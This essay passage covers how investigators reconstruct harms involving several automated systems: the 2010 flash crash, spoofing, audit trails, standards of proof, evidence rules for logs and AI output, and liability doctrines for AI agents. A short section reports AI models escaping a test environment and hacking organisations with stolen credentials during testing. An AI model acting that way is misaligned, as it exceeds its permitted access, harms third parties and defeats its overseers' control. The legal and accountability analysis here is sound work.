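A rumour had blamed the crash on such an error, a huge mistaken order to sell shares in Procter & Gamble. The timing alone ruled this out as the trigger, because Procter & Gamble's shares plunged after the E-mini had already fallen.

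To find who had started the crash, the staffs concentrated on the ten firms with the largest positions on each side of the market. About 250 firms had traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. One firm stood out because it had only sold, trading from 2:32 to 2:51. The agencies did not name it, but MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) noted that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which denied responsibility.

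Starting with the largest traders is a sensible way to save time, but it makes it harder to find a harm that many small traders caused together. It can also miss a trader whose orders influenced others but were never executed.

The futures records were detailed enough for Kirilenko and colleagues to follow the trades of every account in the market. For every E-mini trade, CME gives the CFTC a record of the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and the time. The time is accurate only to the second, but a sequence number puts trades within the same second in order. A single exchange can order trades without precise clocks because they all pass through the same system.

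Nothing comparable existed for shares, which trade on many exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources that regulators had instead:

- *Blue sheets*, named after the paper forms that came before the electronic version, are records that brokers supply when a regulator asks. They cover completed trades, but not orders that brokers changed, sent elsewhere or cancelled.
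- OATS, an audit trail run by the brokers' regulator FINRA, did record orders. It began with shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange and took in all exchange-listed shares only in 2011, after the crash.
- Individual exchanges had their own audit trails and order records, in their own formats.

To link two such records, an investigator needs a field that both contain, such as an order number. Where there was no such field, or it was not specific enough, regulators had to match the records by hand or leave them unmatched. The SEC calls combining these sources cumbersome, slow and prone to error. No source at the time let the staffs follow a share order from venue to venue across the whole market.

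Timing was another problem. On the day of the crash, some New York Stock Exchange quotes reached the public price feed late, with timestamps that made them look current. Anyone who rebuilt the market from that feed would see prices that were no longer available. Traders relying on it at the time saw the same stale prices, so an investigator trying to explain their decisions needs both the prices that existed and the prices each firm could see.

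The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list of the official documents, dates the final findings to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The fall in the E-mini that the staffs had to explain lasted less than 14 minutes.

### Where the explanations conflict

CME Group quickly objected to the emphasis on one sale. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day and less than 9% of trading while the algorithm ran. It added that more than half of them were sold while the price was rising. CME considered the sale a legitimate hedge that followed ordinary market practice.

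The comparison with the whole day's trading is weak because trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The better measure is how many contracts traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the algorithm sold about 35,000 before the pause. Longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs had to take the rest, and these buyers were becoming scarce.

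As CME noted, the price recovered after the five-second pause while the same algorithm was still selling. It sold roughly another 40,000 contracts during the recovery, so its selling was not enough to push the price down without a shortage of buyers. This is evidence against treating the sale as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule the sale out as a cause, since the joint report also describes a market already short of buyers.

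Sources also disagree about how the algorithm sold. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the algorithm never used *marketable* orders, which trade at once against a buyer already waiting. If it had only posted offers and waited for buyers, it could hardly have used up the existing buy orders itself. Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), who studied the large seller's own trading, instead found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade at once. Kirilenko and colleagues report both claims, but Menkveld and Yueshen's looks better supported because the seller's records include each order's type, which can only be guessed from public prices.

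The role of the high-frequency firms is harder to settle. The joint report described them as selling aggressively as prices fell. CME had said in May that its own inquiry found no sign that high-frequency trading had played a part, and that automated trading had helped keep the market stable.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these firms behaved differently during the crash. They classified accounts by their trading on 3 to 5 May, the three days before, so that behaviour on 6 May could not affect the labels. An account counted as an intermediary if it built up no large position and kept returning to its usual holdings. The busiest intermediaries were labelled High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second.

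The relationship for High Frequency Traders was the same while prices were crashing as on the days before, but it changed for Market Makers. Both groups held more contracts as prices fell, which doesn't fit the idea that they simply sold everything.

A program can behave exactly as usual and still be a cause, as the booksellers' programs did, so this finding does not clear high-frequency firms of blame, although it is often read that way. On ordinary days, High Frequency Traders tended to buy the last contracts available at a price just before the price rose. In a falling market, the same habit would mean selling to the last buyers at each price just before it dropped, which could speed up a fall with no change in behaviour. An early version of the paper was closer to this view, concluding that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the market more volatile by how they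 responded to the selling.

The joint report relied in part on that early version, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than if each had reached it independently. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the CFTC checked how the paper grouped and presented the account data before publication. None of this makes the result wrong, but outsiders would struggle to repeat the analysis because the data are confidential.

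### Explanations that can all be true

According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that *order-flow toxicity* was abnormally high for hours before the crash. High toxicity is a sign that market makers may be losing money to better-informed traders. If market makers respond to such losses by trading less, this would help explain why buyers were already scarce at 2:32, but not why the price fell when it did.

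Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY, a large fund that follows the S&P 500, may have broken down. When the E-mini gets cheaper than the fund, arbitrageurs normally buy the E-mini and sell the fund, which brings in money from the much larger stock market. Without arbitrageurs, E-mini sellers have to find buyers among futures traders alone. This would be another reason the price fell so far, and it doesn't contradict the report's account of the original sale.

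Madhavan (2012) looked at the final stage, when exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) sold at absurd prices. Trading in the funds that reached stub quotes (placeholder quotes set far from the market price) was split among an unusually large number of venues. This may explain why some funds fared much worse than others, but not why the market was falling.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 counts including fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, so that other traders see selling pressure that isn't real. Sarao had modified ordinary trading software to do this automatically. On 6 May 2010, he placed sell orders worth about $200 million and changed or replaced them some 19,000 times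 before cancelling them. The CFTC said he was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash.

Cancelled orders never become trades, so they don't appear in a record of completed trades. An investigator has to look at the orders themselves, link those from the same account, and distinguish them from the many thousands of others that were placed and cancelled that afternoon for legitimate reasons.

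According to prosecutors, Sarao's program ran until about 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders can't have been among the sell orders that traders saw when the buyers ran out at 2:45. They could still have contributed earlier in the day by making traders more cautious about buying. His orders were also about a twentieth of the size of the fund company's sale, although comparing real sales with orders that were never meant to trade is not straightforward.

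The case shows an omission in the joint report but doesn't contradict it. The report began with a market that was already volatile and short of buyers, and Sarao may be one reason for that. The two accounts would conflict only if someone claimed that either the sale or the spoofing was enough to cause the crash alone. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, so no trial tested how much he had contributed. Neither offense requires proof that the conduct crashed a market.

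Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much each factor mattered. The seller's records can settle the dispute over order types, but they cannot show how far the market would have fallen without the fund's sale or without Sarao. Other sellers might have used up the remaining demand anyway, which would make the crash a case of overdetermination. No reconstruction so far has been able to rerun the afternoon's trading to test this.

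### Records that regulators can join

The SEC proposed a remedy on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash and long before the joint report was ready. It adopted the final version, known as Rule 613, in 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build a *consolidated audit trail* to track every order in US shares and listed options from start to finish.

The audit trail joins records in much the way that an investigator would, except that the firms prepare for it in advance. Suppose a broker receives an order to buy 500 shares and sends it to an exchange:

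1. The broker reports that it received the order, with the time and its own order number.
2. It reports sending the order to the exchange, with an identifier that the exchange will also record.
3. The exchange reports receiving the order under that identifier, and then any change, cancellation or trade.
4. The operator of the audit trail matches these identifiers in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain", and gives the whole sequence a single number.

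If the order passes through three brokers, the chain just has more links. A regulator can then retrieve the order's whole history without asking each firm for its part. The audit trail includes cancelled orders, so it can help regulators find spoofing.

The original proposal would have required firms to report in real time. The final rule barred the exchanges from setting a deadline earlier than 8 a.m. on the next trading day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. That is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a crash. The rule also required exchanges and brokers to synchronise their clocks and record times in milliseconds or smaller units.

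A time recorded in milliseconds may not be accurate to the millisecond. The plan that put Rule 613 into effect lets brokers' clocks differ from official US time by up to 50 milliseconds, and exchanges' clocks by up to 0.1 milliseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore disagree by as much as 100 milliseconds, the same margin as in the earlier battery example. In the seconds before the 2010 pause, high-frequency firms traded about 1,800 contracts a second, or about 180 every 100 milliseconds. At that speed, an investigator often could not tell from two brokers' records alone which of them acted first, although an exchange's more precise record might show it.

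The EU set a tighter standard for the fastest traders. From January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/574 required firms using high-frequency algorithms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. For most other automated trading, the limit was one millisecond. Two clocks that met the 100-microsecond limit could differ by at most 200 microseconds, which is less than the average gap between contracts in those busiest seconds of 2010. But trades come in bursts, so even this standard would leave some of them out of order. The regulation also left authorities to combine the firms' order records themselves.

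#### The audit trail in 2026

The SEC approved the plan for the audit trail in 2016, and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash. It is much larger and more expensive than the SEC expected. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget began at over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million after a series of cuts.

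Privacy concerns have also changed what the Consolidated Audit Trail contains. In January 2026 the SEC removed the requirement to collect customer and account information, and let the exchanges delete the names and addresses already in the system. Regulators can still use a coded customer number to quickly follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker separately to learn who that customer is.

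Opponents have challenged the audit trail in court, including the SEC's authority to require it and its funding. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a funding order, and a new one faced a challenge in March 2026. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 itself, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The audit trail would continue under the proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would take it over from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress, while firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing system continues in the meantime.

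Firms' duties would also stay much the same. A broker that reports its orders correctly and on time has met its audit trail obligations, even if those orders helped drain liquidity from the market. It doesn't have to find out how its algorithm affected anyone else's, or help explain a market-wide event. EU clock rules likewise make it easier for an authority to put events in order, but they don't require any firm to explain what caused them. In both systems someone else has to do the analysis, as the staffs of two agencies did in 2010.

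Investigating a repeat of the 2010 crash would again require both agencies. The consolidated audit trail covers shares and listed options, but not trades and orders in futures such as the E-mini. To trace a fall that began in the E-mini and spread to shares, investigators would still have to join the audit trail to records from CME, which has a different regulator.

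## How strong the proof must be in each kind of inquiry

Investigators will rarely be certain of an explanation, even after joining the records and testing it. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on who will use it, because safety agencies, regulators, civil courts and criminal courts require different strengths of proof and don't always apply them to the same question.

Most of these bodies express their standard only in words, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, sea and rail accidents, also gives a number. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a *contributing factor* as an event or condition without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of 66% or more.

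| Inquiry | What someone has to show | Strength required |
|---|---|---|
| US transport accident investigation | The "probable cause" | No number |
| ATSB investigation | A contributing factor | 66% or more |
| Incident report under the EU AI Act | A causal link, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one | No number |
| Civil claim | Each element of the claim | More than 50% |
| Criminal charge | Each element of the offence | Beyond reasonable doubt, with no official number |

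Suppose a neighbourhood loses power after two companies' batteries disconnect from the grid, as in the earlier example. An investigator concludes that the power would have had a 60% chance of staying on if company A's battery had stayed connected. If the AI Act covers this kind of incident, that is very likely enough to require a report. It is also enough to prove causation in a civil court, but far too little for a criminal conviction. Under its own test, the ATSB would not class A's disconnection as a contributing factor, but it could still list it as an "other factor that increased risk", a category that includes factors whose contribution can't be determined from the evidence.

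For causes further back, the ATSB's test can be easier to pass than a civil court's. Suppose better evidence raises the chance that A's disconnection contributed to the power cut to 70%, and there is also a 70% chance that a recent software update made the battery disconnect. The ATSB judges each link separately, so the update counts as a contributing factor because it probably led to another one. A court would ask whether the update caused the power cut. If the two links are independent, the chance that both hold is 49%, which is too low for a civil court, where the figure must exceed 50%.

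The ATSB acknowledges this difference in a longer report on its methods. Its standard of proof is higher than a civil court's for factors close to the accident, but the connection to the accident generally weakens as investigators move further back. The ATSB accepts this because changes to remote factors, such as a company's procedures, would often do the most for safety.

Australian courts also expect stronger evidence when a finding is serious or inherently unlikely, or has grave consequences for someone, even though the civil standard of proof stays the same. The ATSB applies this principle only to some extent because it does not assign blame.

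Numbers like these are judgements, and the ATSB says investigators can rarely calculate them. Its investigators instead list the evidence for each key finding in a table, noting each item's strengths and weaknesses and whether it supports or opposes the finding. They also check whether any evidence that should exist if the finding were true is missing. This check would be useful when two operators supply the records, because each has a reason to leave out evidence that points to its own system.

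### The arithmetic of a chain

An explanation that runs through several systems usually has several links, and each may look convincing by itself. For the power cut, an investigator might need to show that:

1. A's log is genuine.
2. A's battery disconnected before B's.
3. A's disconnection set off B's.
4. The two disconnections together cut the power.

If each link is 90% certain and the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Blaming the software update adds three more links: that the update was installed on that battery, that it changed the voltage at which the battery disconnects, and that the battery would have stayed connected at the old setting. With seven links at 90%, the chance that all of them hold falls to 48%. To reach 95% with seven links, each would have to be about 99.3% certain.

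The chance that all seven links hold depends on how likely they are to fail together. If they all depend on the same log and are certain to hold if it is genuine, a 90% chance that it is genuine gives the whole chain a 90% chance. If each link has a 90% chance but no two can fail together, the chain's chance is 30%. An investigator can account for this by estimating each link's probability on the assumption that the earlier links hold, and then multiplying the estimates.

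The result is the probability of one particular account, so it can understate the case against A. If the update could also have cut the power in another way, the chance that it was a cause is higher than 48%. A replay can also shorten the chain. If an investigator reverses the update, reruns everything up to the power cut and finds that the power stays on, that one test covers several links. The test is only as reliable as the copies of the systems it uses.

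### Why courts don't usually multiply

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. *AUDITA* reports its findings under the same four headings.

Civil courts usually require each element to be more likely than not, without combining the probabilities. When duty and harm are certain, a claimant who proves breach and causation to 70% each therefore wins, even if the chance that both are true is only 49%. Critics object that a defendant can lose although the claim as a whole is probably false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this problem well known in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

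Multiplying would have odd results too. A claimant who proved four independent elements to 80% each would lose, because the product is 41%. A legislature could make claims harder to win just by splitting one element into two. In practice the elements often depend on the same evidence, and judges and juries seldom have figures to multiply.

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue instead that courts compare complete explanations, so a claimant's account with a probability of 49% can beat a defendant's best alternative at 20%. The defendant's account also has several parts, so it would be unfair to multiply the probabilities of the parts only for the claimant. However, the remaining 31% belongs to explanations that neither side has offered, and that share could be large when there are several autonomous systems and incomplete logs.

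Uncertainty can still add up over a long causal chain. All seven links in the example belong to one element, causation, which the claimant has to prove as a whole. A defendant could reasonably argue that seven findings at 90% aren't enough. Some laws ease the claimant's task by presuming causation or shifting the burden of proof.

### What courts require of logs and replays

A court must admit evidence before weighing it. For machine records, US judges distinguish between *authenticity*, meaning that an item is what a party claims it is, and *reliability*, meaning that its content can be trusted. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that authenticity has the lower threshold. A party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine, and for computer output a certificate may be enough. For an expert's opinion, Rule 702 requires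 the party offering it to show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

When a log shows that an agent sent an order at 14:02, the main question is whether the log is authentic. A replay showing that the harm would not have happened without that order is closer to an expert opinion, so its method matters too. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction because it lets a party authenticate output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, describes a warning from the rules committee's adviser that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine evidence.

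Even the authenticity of ordinary logs can be challenged. *AUDITA* points out that logs built for debugging don't prove who or what wrote each entry, or in what order, and may have gaps that nobody can detect. The signatures and hash chains described earlier help with all three problems.

For reliability, the best guide is the draft note in Furman's report to a proposed rule on AI evidence. Its main considerations would apply to a replay roughly as follows:

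- **Inputs.** The restored systems, data and messages should match those in the incident, including the other operator's.
- **Validation.** Someone should have tested the method in similar circumstances. *AUDITA*'s tests used simulated robots and mathematics problems, which leaves some distance to a dispute between two companies' live agents.
- **Reproducibility.** The judge should know what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the result. An exact replay does well here. With a hosted model, *AUDITA* can at least report how closely the rerun followed the recorded actions.
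- **Access.** The other side and independent evaluators should be able to examine the system, and the other side should learn how and why it works. An operator that keeps its model secret may find it hard to rely on a replay made with that model.

The draft note would have judges exclude an AI system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could overcome the exclusion with validation studies that show a low error rate. Language models that read a log and name the agent at fault would struggle to meet that condition. Even EMFA, the strongest of the methods compared earlier, named the wrong agent in about a quarter of the failures from the hand-designed team.

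Someone might also use AI to fabricate the log itself. Under a working draft of Rule 901(c), a party alleging this would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the log would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. In a survey reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake.

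### Rule 707 and changes elsewhere

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close a gap in Rule 702. Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert witness relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party submits the AI's output directly or through an employee who only ran the system. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to that output if it would count as expert opinion coming from a person.

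The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* sets out the main objections. The American Association for Justice feared that the original wording, "machine-generated evidence", would make routine material such as location data and security footage harder to admit. Others expected the cost of technical experts to favour richer parties. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 was already sufficient.

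In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system and would accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided to consult technology experts before sending the new version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away. A symposium on whether the rules were needed was scheduled for October, and by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

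The delay probably matters little to a company that presents a replay through an expert, because Rule 702 already applies. It matters more if an operator submits a language model's analysis of a log through an employee who can't explain how the model works.

Canada has moved further, and the Canadian Judicial Council has published guidance for judges on digital evidence that may involve AI. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the guidance as a non-binding explanation of existing law. A claim that evidence is fake needs support from the other evidence in the case. Ontario planned to go beyond guidance with civil rules on AI-generated evidence, and the draft text was due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

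In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption drew heavy criticism after Post Office branch managers were wrongly convicted on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the approach to software evidence in criminal cases. Such a presumption makes it especially hard to challenge another operator's log, because the evidence of a fault is usually inside that operator's system.

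In the EU, rules on admitting evidence are mostly national, but the new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Safety findings that courts may not use

A claimant can't always use a safety agency's account of an accident, even though it may be the most thorough one. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a civil action for damages arising from a matter in the report.

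The ban on using accident reports in court began as a compromise. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) describes how the Commerce Department began investigating air crashes in 1926 but soon stopped publishing its findings after airlines objected. Officials feared that lawyers would use the findings in lawsuits and that pilots would stop talking to investigators. One complained in 1930 that his department would have to appear in civil cases "from now until doomsday". After a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, investigators issued conflicting explanations and had to retract them. In 1934 Congress required public reports on the probable cause of fatal accidents and gave investigators the power to compel evidence, but kept the reports out of court.

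Courts have long read the ban more narrowly than its wording. They generally admit the NTSB's factual reports and exclude its conclusions on probable cause. But in many cases the agency has since combined facts and conclusions in a single report, and some judges have excluded the whole document. After a fishing boat sank and six people died, a judge barred the families' expert from mentioning any facts or conclusions based on such a report. In another case, the claimants offered to repeat the NTSB's findings without naming the agency. The judge refused, observing that "[p]assive voice may obscure who made the determination" without changing where it came from.

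The ban makes it easier for witnesses to speak openly and keeps investigators out of private disputes. It also lets investigators report remote or uncertain factors that a court would not accept as proved, and it protects defendants from a conclusion that may be wrong. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, from AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that lawsuits have sometimes uncovered further facts and led to a different finding of fault.

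The drawback is that somebody has to do the work twice. An expert who only repeats the NTSB's conclusions risks exclusion, and Rosa adds that lawsuits can stall for a long time while the parties wait for the agency to release data or wreckage. Repeating the work could be particularly expensive for an interaction harm. Suppose the NTSB reran two companies' driving systems together and concluded that their reactions to each other had caused a crash. An injured passenger might be able to use the recorded speeds and positions, but would need an expert to repeat the analysis, and that expert would need access to both companies' systems.

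### Intent when an agent acted unprompted

In a criminal case, even perfect proof of causation may not be enough, because many offences also require a guilty state of mind. This became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI's system left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and that Meta and Google made similar disclosures.

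The obvious US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker there was no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's own intention to the company that ran it.

Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, saw more scope for prosecution. He said that prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and might choose to make an example of one whose agent caused substantial damage. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's offence of recklessly causing damage still requires intentional access without authorisation.

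Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. On that approach, the important evidence is what the company knew about its model and what safeguards it had. Investigators can't learn this from a joined log and a replay of the incident, so they would need internal test results, warnings from staff and records of earlier incidents. The 2026 disclosures may make it harder for a company to say later that it didn't know this could happen.

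The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Intent was easier to prove in Navinder Sarao's spoofing case, because the design of his modified trading software was itself evidence of it.

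## Civil liability when several systems contributed

Suppose AI agents from three companies can adjust a homeowner's heating. The companies are her energy supplier, the firm that lets the house to guests for part of the year, and the firm that maintains the boiler. On a freezing January night while she is away, one of the agents turns the heating off, the pipes burst, and the repairs cost €30,000. The thermostat recorded the command, but all three agents use the same login, so the record doesn't show which one sent it.

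To win in a civil court, she normally has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the damage. If the three agents are equally likely to have caused it, the probability for each is one in three, and she loses against every company even though one of the agents certainly did. She would also lose if there were only two equally likely agents, because the probability for each would be 50% and she has to show more than that.

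Courts have made exceptions that let victims recover money without a full account of the causes, mostly in cases about guns, drugs and asbestos. These exceptions have conditions that cases involving AI agents may not meet.

### Shifting the burden of proof

The classic exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Summers was hunting quail with two other men, Tice and Simonson, in 1945. A bird flew up between them and Summers, and both men fired in his direction from 75 yards away with the same type of gun and shot. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another hit his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and only one of the guns could have fired that pellet.

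The court found both men negligent and held that each was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it. Without this rule, both could escape liability by blaming each other. The court added that defendants are ordinarily in a better position to know who caused the injury, but it later explained that the rule doesn't require this. The two men had fired at the same moment and knew no more than Summers did about whose pellet hit him.

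Operators of AI agents often know more than the victim about what their agents did. Suppose all three heating companies were negligent because each had an agent that was able to turn off the heating in freezing weather without any safeguard. Under the *Summers* rule, each company could clear itself with a complete log showing that its agent never sent the command to turn off the heating. A company that kept no log would struggle to do so. The rule therefore gives operators a reason to keep good records, although a court would still have to decide whether to trust a log that only the company controlled.

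The rule shifts the burden only if everyone who might have caused the harm acted wrongfully and the claimant has sued them all. If the letting firm took reasonable precautions and its agent found a way around them, the firm may have caused the harm without doing anything wrong, so the burden does not shift. If the shared password had leaked, any agent on the internet could have sent the command, and the three companies could reasonably object to paying for harm that a stranger may have caused.

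### Liability by market share

The same court, the Supreme Court of California, relaxed the second limit in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had given pregnant women the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and it caused cancer in some of their daughters at least 10 or 12 years later. By then Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies had made DES, all from the same formula, and only five were before the court. The company responsible might well not have been among them, so the majority would not apply *Summers* as it stood.

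It measured the chances by sales instead. Sindell's lawyers said that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the DES on the market. If so, there was only a 10% chance that the company responsible would escape. The court's rule works like this:

1. The claimant sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the product that could have harmed her.
2. Each maker can escape by proving that it could not have made the product in question. One company had already done so by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.
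3. Each remaining maker pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market.

The majority did not define "substantial", though it mentioned a suggestion of 75% to 80%. In 1985, the Supreme Court of California decided that suing a single maker with 10% of the market was not enough. In 1988, it confirmed that each maker pays only for its own market share, so a claimant who sues companies with 90% of the market recovers at most 90% of her loss.

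The argument for the rule depends on there being many victims. If 1,000 women each lost $1 million, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200 million in total, roughly the harm its own pills caused. In any single case, though, it would pay for an injury it probably did not cause. Three of the seven judges dissented, largely for that reason.

Market-share liability rarely suits AI agents. All DES pills were equally dangerous, but two agents built on the same language model can have different instructions and permissions. A company might run 80% of the agents on a platform and add almost no risk because its agents have read-only access. It would still owe 80% of the damages if a court divided them by number of agents. The rule works better for identical software that causes many similar losses, such as thousands of copies of one shopping agent placing false orders from untraceable accounts.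 But identical software usually has one developer, who would be easier to sue. The homeowner's case involves three different agents and one incident, so the rule would not help her.

### Liability for increasing a risk

English law went further for one disease, mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in most and perhaps all cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the cases of workers who had breathed asbestos dust in several jobs. Medical science could not establish whether a single fibre or many had triggered the disease, so the workers could not show which job was responsible, and every employer could escape liability under the but-for test. The judges relaxed that test. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fairchild reasoning published*, a worker could recover full damages from any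 employer whose breach of duty had materially increased the risk.

Four years later, the House of Lords decided *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), which concerned a man who had worked with asbestos for two employers and while self-employed. The judges allowed the claim even though some of the exposure was nobody else's fault. However, they held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Asbestos victims often fall ill decades later, when some of their employers no longer exist, so many would have lost part of their compensation under this ruling. Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma within three months. The UK Supreme Court later stated the rule for that disease as making anyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust liable for the whole loss. Liability is still proportional, as in *Barker*, if a court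 applies the exception to anything else.

This approach would suit the homeowner better than *Summers* because she could sue one company without bringing in the others. But an English court would probably hesitate to extend it to her. The workers in *Fairchild* lacked proof because science could not provide it, while the gap in her evidence exists because three companies shared a login. The judges in *Barker* also limited the exception to causes that work in the same way, like dust from different workplaces. Three agents that could each have sent the same command arguably meet that condition, but a combination of an agent, a worn valve and a power cut would not.

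### Proportional liability

A more general solution is to drop the 50% threshold and make each party that may have caused the damage pay in proportion to the chance that it did. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, which a group of legal scholars published in 2005, propose this in Article 3:103. It applies when several activities could each have caused the damage alone and nobody knows which one did. Each activity then counts as a cause "to the extent corresponding to the likelihood" that it caused the damage. The principles are a non-binding model for legislators and judges.

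An expert could estimate the likelihoods by replay. Suppose the expert runs each company's agent 1,000 times with that night's weather and messages. The energy agent turns the heating off in 9 runs, the letting agent in 6 and the boiler agent in 5. If the agents had the same number of chances to act on the real night, the probabilities are 9/20, 6/20 and 5/20, or 45%, 30% and 25%. The companies would then owe €13,500, €9,000 and €7,500, whereas under the ordinary standard none of them would owe anything.

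The scheme is less harsh than making one company pay for everything, but the expert can't estimate the probabilities by replay unless all three companies cooperate. If the homeowner might have turned the heating off herself by mistake, she bears the share corresponding to that chance under Article 3:106. Article 3:103 covers only causation, so a claimant still needs a basis for holding a company liable, such as negligence.

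The principles have a separate rule for damage to which many parties each contributed a little. If it is certain that nobody caused all of the damage or any identifiable part of it, Article 3:105 presumes that those who probably contributed caused equal shares. This is a workable answer to what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, but it would treat a company whose agent made one request the same as a company whose agent made thousands, unless better evidence distinguished their contributions.

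### Joint and several liability

These rules determine which companies are liable, and another determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which must then recover the others' shares from them. The table applies both kinds of rule to the homeowner's €30,000, assuming that all three companies were negligent, that the replay figures are right, and that a court would extend each rule to her case.

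| Rule | All three companies can pay | The boiler company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard of proof | €0 | €0 |
| Burden shifts to the defendants (*Summers*) | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Increased risk, with joint and several liability (*Fairchild*) | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Shares by risk (*Barker*) or by likelihood (Article 3:103) | €30,000 | €22,500 |

Under joint and several liability, the homeowner doesn't need to know how the three companies should divide the bill. If the energy supplier pays her, it has to seek money from the other two, and it bears the loss if one of them is bankrupt or can't be found. This protects victims when another agent's operator is anonymous or abroad. But it is hard on a wealthy company whose agent played a small part, because claimants will sue whoever can pay. Many US states have restricted the rule for this reason. Since 1986, defendants in California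 negligence cases have owed only their own shares of losses such as pain and suffering.

Joint and several liability applies only once a claimant has established that at least one party is liable. How she establishes this depends on whether that party did something wrong.

### When nobody was at fault

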